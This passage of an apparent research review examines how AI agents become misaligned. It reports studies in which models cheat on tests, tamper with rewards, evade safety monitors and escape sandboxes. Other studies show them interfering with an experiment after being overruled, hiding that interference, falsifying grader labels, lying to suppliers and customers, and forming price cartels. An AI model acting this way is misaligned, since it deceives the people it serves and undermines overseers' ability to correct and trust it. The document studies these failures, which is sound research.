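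Inoculation does not stop the cheating itself. When an agent fakes a passing test, the user still has a broken program, even if the agent behaves well otherwise. Developers would therefore also want to repair the faulty tasks they know about, and use inoculation for the faults nobody has found.

This study was artificial mainly in that the model first read about the cheats and then trained on tasks where they worked. This made cheating far more common than it would be in careful training.

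### From cheating to harmful actions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment on a larger, Opus-class model. The company trained the model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks. In each, a model had cheated during real training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, including some belonging to third parties. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

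Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The extra training is the likely cause, because the earlier version differs only in lacking it. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic's announcement describes the behaviours but not how often each occurred. The result is also closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a normal product, because the model was trained on 80 faulty tasks with no protection.

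Still, such faults are not rare in practice. In spring 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

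The announcement also describes a small, naturally occurring example of behaviour learned on some tasks spreading to others. Some tasks used to train Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a reviewer. The model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It also added many caveats to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

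Anthropic suspects that its remaining faulty training environments contributed to real incidents in the summer of 2026. It adds that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

### The same models in different roles

A general-purpose agent can work as a researcher, an office assistant or a grader, and good behaviour in one role may not carry over to another. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in simulated jobs and looked for serious failures. A second AI model played the people and tools in most scenarios, and a third classified the results.

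In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company on an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has already objected, but the team has decided to go ahead. In another, a company founder asks the agent to help close down a business, and the files show an unexplained payment to the founder. In a third, the agent labels transcripts of other models by whether each model followed its operator's instructions. Agents also coached people to disclose confidential information.

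The table gives results for five of the models. Interference means the agent blocked or changed the experiment without permission, whether or not it told the team.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered company records to hide evidence | Gave a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
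| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |

Every model did far better on one measure than on another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the test for altered records but was an unreliable grader.

In the research scenario, most models that interfered told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of its 19 cases. In one of these, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6 hid a change once, and the other ten models never hid one.

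Behaviour could also vary greatly within a role. In one run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sent misleading notices to investors and altered a record. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, without telling the founder, it passed private information to a lawyer and later warned investors. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have refused to help further, because an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt could do serious harm by acting alone.

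### When a grader cares about the result

The labelling task provides the best evidence about cause, because the researchers could change one sentence and leave the rest unchanged. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct label for each was "non-compliant", and each grader labelled every transcript five times under each condition.

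The standard prompt said that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 86% of cases. The figure was 17% when the prompt said instead that the developer would train against transcripts labelled "compliant", and 28% when it included neither statement. For Claude Opus 4.8, replacing the first statement with the second reduced wrong labels from 74% to 3%.

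The transcripts and correct answers had not changed, so the stated use of the labels caused the difference. In some of the written reasoning, the grader recognised the refusal and then chose the false label to protect it. Disapproval of surveillance is welcome in a model asked to build a surveillance system, but here similar disapproval made the grader's labels unreliable.

A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 7%, but it also led the model to return no valid label in 76% of cases, mostly because it refused to choose. Lynch and colleagues count such refusals as acceptable. When given the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Claude graders mostly declined, but several still gave false labels, in up to 27% of cases.

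The rates in this study are not a sound basis for ranking developers. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and refined the scenarios on a few models, so a low failure rate in another model may only mean that they did not find its weak point. They chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, which could explain why other companies' models made better graders. Also, a model with no failures in only 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

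Some models also suspected that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, more than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

### Whether more variety makes the problem worse

Training on one task can affect behaviour in another only if the system performs both. To that extent, generality creates the problem, since a program that only writes code cannot give bad medical advice. Almost all of these experiments compare general models with other general models, so they provide little evidence on whether a more general agent misbehaves more often.

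These experiments give some evidence that variety in training can have good or bad effects. Adding a few levels with the coin in a new place helped the CoinRun agent learn the right goal, and more varied safety training helped Anthropic's cheating model. But Betley and colleagues found that training on 6,000 different examples of insecure code caused much more misalignment than the same amount of training on 500 repeated examples. Variety seems to make a model generalise more from its examples, whether the behaviour it learns is good or bad.

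In a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on a single job, such as processing refunds, and another copy on refunds and fifty other jobs, with the same number of refund examples. They could then compare how often each copy does something harmful while processing unusual refunds. If the general copy caused less harm on refunds but more in total, a developer would need to know how much of the total came from doing more kinds of work.

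### Uneven competence

Skills also transfer between tasks, but unevenly. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

METR's tests show the resulting gap. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully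 automate AI research and development.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This is still much weaker than the newer models' results in coding.

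Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it graded models on its own work. Its staff use a checklist of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgement or picking up a style from examples. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

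For example, while running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This conclusion was wrong, but an automatic check would probably have passed the work because the code had run and the numbers were real.

Hong tested six models in November, and again none met the standard, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's general capability index.

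An overall score on that index can also hide differences between subjects where answers are easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Epoch's checklist comes from one organisation and its tasks are mostly research and communication, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the same models can run a warehouse or handle an insurance claim. The scores also don't measure progress towards full automation, since a model may meet the easy requirements first. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

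### Why uneven ability makes trust hard to set

Suppose that checking an agent's work takes 5 minutes and that missing a mistake costs two hours. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 5/120, or about 4%. Now suppose that the agent gets 1% of its coding jobs wrong and 30% of its research plans, and that a user gives it 50 of each. If a check always finds the mistake, and ignoring the time needed to fix it, the expected costs are:

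| What the user checks | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,860 minutes |
| Everything | 500 minutes |
| Only the research plans | 310 minutes |

To check the agent's work efficiently, the user needs to know the error rate for each kind of work. A user who has seen only the agent's code would have good reason to trust the agent and check nothing, while one who knows only the overall error rate of 15.5% would check everything.

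A user needs to check about 75 jobs of one kind, and find no mistakes, to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate on that kind of work is below 4%. An agent that does 200 kinds of work would need 15,000 such checks, and a new version of the model could make the results out of date. The developer of a narrow tool has to check only one kind of work for each version.

People also tend to judge ability on one task from performance on another, which works better for human colleagues than for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this habit using about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A strong answer to a hard question had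 led people to trust the model on questions it then got wrong.

The work that most needs checking is often the hardest to check. A program can test code in seconds, but someone has to read a research plan closely to find its flaw, and may need to know the subject as well as the person who would otherwise have written it. If checking each plan in the example takes an hour instead of 5 minutes, the user loses more time by checking the plans than by missing their mistakes. The user would then do better to write the plans without the agent if each takes less than about 36 minutes to write.

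Epoch has dealt with this by trusting models with one task at a time. It removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch's designers still make the more complex graphics, because the same model produced one that was too cluttered to communicate clearly, even after seeing many examples of Epoch's style.

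## Experiments on long tasks

The half-life model assumes that an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption, that an agent is as likely to get a late step wrong as an early one. They used a task so simple that failures could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge.

The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The main tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance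 of getting each turn right would take 69 turns to reach that point.

The models became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length has some effect. It fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

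Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier turns were correct, but got worse as the share of errors in those turns rose.

The most effective remedy Sinha and colleagues tried was to let the model reason before each answer. Qwen3 models trained to do this were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their context were right or wrong. Removing old turns from the context also helped, but only because this task needs just the latest total. An agent that must remember an instruction from the first hour could not drop old turns so freely. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checking used up the context window and sometimes introduced new errors.

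Most leading agents now reason before they act, so the effect in its original form applies less to them. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of the task in a single response at 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, could carry out 432. But adding numbers gives a model little opportunity to form a false belief about its situation and act on it. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

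### A simulated vending machine

False beliefs caused most of the trouble when agents first tried to run a small business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could save notes.

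Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But every model had runs that collapsed, and in Sonnet's worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

The collapses often began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, when they came later in the day. Its attempt to stock the machine then failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages in one run, o3-mini described its actions instead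 of performing them.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits do not cause these breakdowns. Across nine models, the day on which sales stopped had only a weak correlation (0.17) with the day on which the context window filled up. Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its window was full. These results are good evidence that a growing window was not the only cause, but weaker evidence against forgetting, because a full window loses its oldest text at every step and that loss could still affect an agent 51 days later.

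The best models no longer collapse like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the test Backlund and Petersson developed there, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A conference slide from AI Engineer (2026) lists the test at about 2,000 turns, and the other agent tests at 175 or fewer. According to Andon Labs, the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, give or take $1,074. Claude Opus 5 was more variable, averaging $11,182, give or take $2,094.

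### Profit at other people's expense

As agents became better at staying on task, deception became a visible problem. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the test partly by lying. The model told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, and it deceived suppliers about its past purchases.

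Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar behaviour in September's models. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told another that it was paying $1.00. The first supplier had refused that price, but the second matched it. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and made this routine by writing it into its notes as a policy.

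Andon Labs also runs an "arena" in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other internal business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

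The balances below come from runs in which each model played alone. The descriptions of conduct cover both kinds of run.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
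| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and a customer, and tried to coordinate prices |

The most profitable model was honest, so an agent doesn't need to lie to do well here. It is harder to tell whether lying helps a particular model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels cannot explain the gap in the table, because a model playing alone has nobody to collude with. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded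 or failed.

These runs also don't show that long tasks cause misconduct. Opus 5.5 lied about soda prices on day 6 of the year. The instructions judge the agent only by its final bank balance, which could produce the same behaviour in a one-week version. A longer run gives an agent more suppliers to deceive and more time to profit from deceiving them, but measuring the effect of length would require running the same job at several lengths.

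Some models also recognise the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper on the test's original version, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. The model suspected that complaints and supplier bankruptcies were traps, placed only small orders, and came twelfth. Its score therefore probably understates how well it could run a business. Suspicion could also make a model behave more or less honestly.

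A newer test avoids this by using real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up businesses and run them on the open internet. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results, published in December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Few human founders make a profit in 77 hours either, so these results are weak evidence of what the agents could do in a year. But they show that ranking agents by profit can reward one for doing almost nothing.

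### Whether agents keep to their goal

An agent in these business tests usually pursues the goal it received, even when its methods are bad. But in goal drift, an agent gradually stops pursuing its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for this in a simulated trading job. They gave an agent a goal, exposed it to competing goals, and compared its choices with a neutral baseline. In some versions, the agent first had to pursue another goal in order to achieve its own. An agent told to cut a portfolio's emissions, for example, might first raise money to do so, then keep raising money as an end in itself.

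All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. Some drifted much more than others. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also found that agents became more prone to repeating patterns as their context grew, and that this contributed to the drift. This would be the same mechanism as self-conditioning, except that the agents were influenced by their past choices rather than by past sums.

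*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) built on the same code to test newer models. On their own, they mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure. But when their context began with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued that agent's drift. Tests that start every agent with an empty context would not reveal this problem, which matters for products in which one model takes over unfinished work from another, perhaps cheaper, model.

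### Sessions that never reset

Most agent tests start with an empty context, even though people often give an agent one job after another in the same session. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) measured what difference this makes by running the same tasks from two existing tests in two ways, either each in a fresh session or many in a row in one session. In GAIA2, an agent handles email, calendars and contacts on a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks per session. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes reported faults in real software, with up to 40 tasks per session. The grading also stayed the same, so any difference in results came from what the agent carried over from earlier tasks.

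Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in long sessions as in fresh ones, with average success rates within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points respectively. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average fell by 5.9 points. Reliability, measured as the share of tasks a model solved in all three attempts, fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's reliability fell by 7.6 points, although its average success rate fell by only 0.2 points.

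All three models also wrote 20 to 60% less text per task in long sessions than in fresh ones, and on the coding tasks they looked at about a quarter to a third fewer files. This saves effort when the agent already knows the code. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took these shortcuts without losing much accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad changes early and then edited existing test files to fit them, 542 times in long sessions compared with 56 in fresh ones.

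One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script worked, so the agent reused it for later tasks, where it would silently miss any contact beyond the limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked for a complete result. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so careful agents may have done better in other ways too.

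A pilot run excluded from the results is more worrying. A setup error in the coding environment had left the correct solutions in a hidden part of the project's history. Agents discovered how to retrieve them during the early tasks and were scoring 100% by the third. A persistent agent can reuse a loophole once it has found it, but this cheating never appeared in fresh sessions because each reset erased the discovery.

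### What summaries lose

In a long session, an instruction such as "leave the billing folder alone" remains in force only if every summary includes it. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that the agent still has it after ten summaries is only about 60%.

There is little direct evidence on how often agents lose instructions this way. The closest evidence comes from Froger and colleagues, who varied the size of the context window. With a window of only 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, the software had to summarise often, and success fell by 2 to 12 points even on separate tasks. In long sessions, two of the models wrote more as they reconstructed what the summaries had dropped.

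Summaries lose useful information, but avoiding them by using a bigger context window seems to be worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, a window of a million tokens let agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of unsummarised history, and all three models did worse than with 200,000. With the larger window, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than in fresh sessions, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower.

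These figures measure completed tasks, so they may not show whether an agent has lost an instruction. An agent that has forgotten where a function is can look it up again, but one that has forgotten a prohibition has no reason to look for it. To test this directly, researchers could state a restriction at the start of a session, let the software summarise the session several times, and then give the agent a good reason to break the restriction. Running the same test without summaries would show how many of the violations the summaries had caused.

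### Training on sequences of tasks

If the problem comes partly from training on isolated tasks, then training inside long sessions should reduce it. Froger and colleagues tried this with Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights. Each exercise began with a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, in which the model had succeeded at only about a quarter of the tasks. The history therefore contained realistic mistakes. The model then attempted six more tasks in a row, and the reward for each one was

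R = 0.85 · (result of this task) + 0.15 · (average result of the later tasks)

The reward for the last of the six was only its own result. The second term gives the model a reason to keep its files and notes useful for later work.

All the training tasks resembled GAIA2, and none involved software engineering. The table shows how the trained model did on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether what it learned carries over to software engineering.

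| Extra training | Fresh sessions | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| One task at a time, from an empty context | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| One task at a time, after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, from an empty context | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row, after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve performance in long sessions. Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history, as the third row shows. Adding the sequence of six tasks raised success by less than a point, well within the margin of error, but the model used 21 to 41% less text across the tests. It also kept checking its work, spending 2.7 turns per task on running tests in long sessions, compared with about 1.1 for the original model.

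The original model lost 20 points in long sessions, far more than the three leading models did, so it had much more room to improve. It is unknown whether the same training would help a model like Opus 4.6, but the result suggests that some failures in long sessions come from how developers train agents, and that developers can reduce them.

### Incoherent failures or a wrong goal

Whether an agent on a long task fails by losing the thread or by steadily pursuing something its user would reject affects what developers should guard against. The incentive argument predicts the second. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives evidence for the first, using a standard way of splitting errors into two parts:

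error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs of the same task, and variance is how much the runs differ from one another. Suppose an agent should refund $100. If it refunds $110 every time, its squared error is 100, all from bias. If it refunds $90 half the time and $110 the other half, its average squared error is also 100, but all from variance. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share would be low if an agent consistently pursued a wrong goal and high if its failures resembled industrial accidents.

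The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer and took more actions, even after the study controlled for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied between experiments. In an artificial task, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew, so larger models' errors were less consistent.

The early vending-machine runs fit this description well, since an agent that emails the FBI about a $2 fee is not pursuing any sensible goal, right or wrong. The loss of reliability in long sessions also fits, because GPT-5.4's results varied more between attempts while their average barely changed.

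But consistent errors can grow even as variance makes up a larger share of the total error, and for safety their size matters more than their share. Suppose that bias² and variance are both 4 on a short task, and that on a long task bias² is 9 and variance is 27. The incoherent share of the error rises from 50% to 75%, but the consistent part, bias², more than doubles.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. An agent that cheats suppliers in every run has a large consistent error if it is judged by honesty, but may have none if it is judged by its bank balance. An agent that deceives a supplier in one run, a customer in the next and a competitor in the third would look variable to anyone comparing the outcomes, though it could be acting purposefully in each run.

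The business simulations suggest that as models improve, their failures can shift from confusion towards coherent misconduct. The 2025 models mostly failed because they became confused, while several 2026 models stayed organised for a simulated year and lied when it helped. Their lies served the goal in their instructions, so they are not evidence that the models had hidden goals of their own. They do show that misconduct can remain after the confusion has gone, and a developer who prepared only for accidents would miss it.

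### Rewarding steps by approval

*MONA* (2025) tests a way to keep training from teaching such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all later reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it only with

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful.

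The agent described earlier can spend two unrewarded steps removing the risk of an interruption, either by backing up its files or by disabling the stop control. Ordinary training credits either action with the reward from the later work it protects. Under MONA, neither action earns an immediate reward, so what the agent learns depends on the overseer's approval. If the overseer approves of backups and disapproves of disabling the control, the agent learns only to back up its files.

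The experiments used three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model reviewing loan applications could learn to hide information in one step for use in the next. In the third, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could block a camera and push in more. Ordinary training led to cheating in all three environments, and MONA largely prevented it without requiring the overseer to detect it.

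The method performs worse whenever the overseer fails to recognise a good strategy, which may happen often on a task of several hundred steps. The language-model environments had only two steps each, so the size of this loss on longer tasks can't be estimated from them. An agent can also learn to make a single step look better than it is. *MONA* argues that this trade-off is acceptable because cheating within one step is easier to deal with than cheating spread over many.

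The sequence training by Froger and colleagues rewards an agent partly for what happens in later tasks. That could teach useful habits such as leaving clear notes, but it also lengthens the period over which a hidden plan could earn reward. In their experiment, rewarding the agent for later tasks improved performance only slightly. A developer worried about long-range plans could therefore probably drop that reward and still train the agent on long histories, with little loss in performance.

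## Experiments on agents that learn from their own experience

An agent that learns after release gets many of its tasks and rewards from the people it serves. Two experiments from 2024 showed how this can go wrong, one by changing a model's weights and the other without doing so.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, because testing manipulative chatbots on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned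 to give it.

It learned this even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. It recognised those users from cues in the conversation, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

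The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot went from lying to talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. Experiments with simulated users cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but the 2% result suggests that a small minority could be enough for a chatbot to learn it.

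*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in models whose weights stayed fixed. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays while a second copy scored them and suggested changes. The second copy's scores rose and stayed high, but human readers thought the essays got worse in the last round. A third copy, which had not seen the earlier drafts, roughly agreed with the humans, so the history shared by the first two copies seems to have inflated the scores. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.

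That effect ends with the conversation, so it does not yet count as learning during deployment. In 2025, researchers began testing agents that save what they learn and use it in later tasks.

### Four routes to harmful learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used "misevolution" to mean learning that leads an agent to harmful behaviour without anyone intending it. They looked for it in the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that the surrounding software makes the model follow).

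To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks the models had generated. All of the models became less safe. The decline was gradual in the two models that the researchers followed for 200 training steps. Before it trained itself, an agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it did neither.

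The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious code, with those strategies in its context. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before it had any memory. It produced working or nearly working malicious code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%.

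Changing an agent's workflow can make it less safe even if the model learns nothing. Shao and colleagues used software to try 20 rounds of changes to the steps a model followed on programming tasks, and kept the version that scored best. That version had the model write three responses and then select one. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The researchers found that the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, which for these requests were often the most harmful. Having three chances to answer can account for most of the fall. If the three responses are independent and the selection step always picks an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three responses are refusals, which happens in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases.

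To test how agents reuse tools they have made, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent might write a program to unpack a compressed folder in the first task and reuse it in the second, where the folder could contain a file designed to overwrite something important. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent left out a check when using it. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent then used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

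The 65.5% figure does not show how much of the danger comes from reuse. To measure that, researchers would need to compare these agents with others that write a new program each time.

### Good ratings and bad service

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat actions that had earned good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and advice to breathe deeply had earned good ratings with earlier patients. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the same to a patient with a gunshot wound.

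With the memory, seven leading models of the time acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without it, none did in any case. The memory clearly caused the failures, but the researchers had written most of it by hand. The test therefore shows that agents follow a misleading record, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would produce one.

In a smaller experiment, an agent running Qwen2.5-72B built up its own record over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Each answer changes the test result by ten percentage points, so the exact figures mean little.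 But the logs show how one event can change an agent's later behaviour, and a monthly test could miss such a change for weeks.

Shao and colleagues' remedies all helped, but none fully solved the problem. For memory, they simply told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision.

| What the researchers measured | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers after a model trained itself | 59.5% | 62.8% |
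| Refusals of malicious coding requests, with memory | 54.4% | 66.9% |
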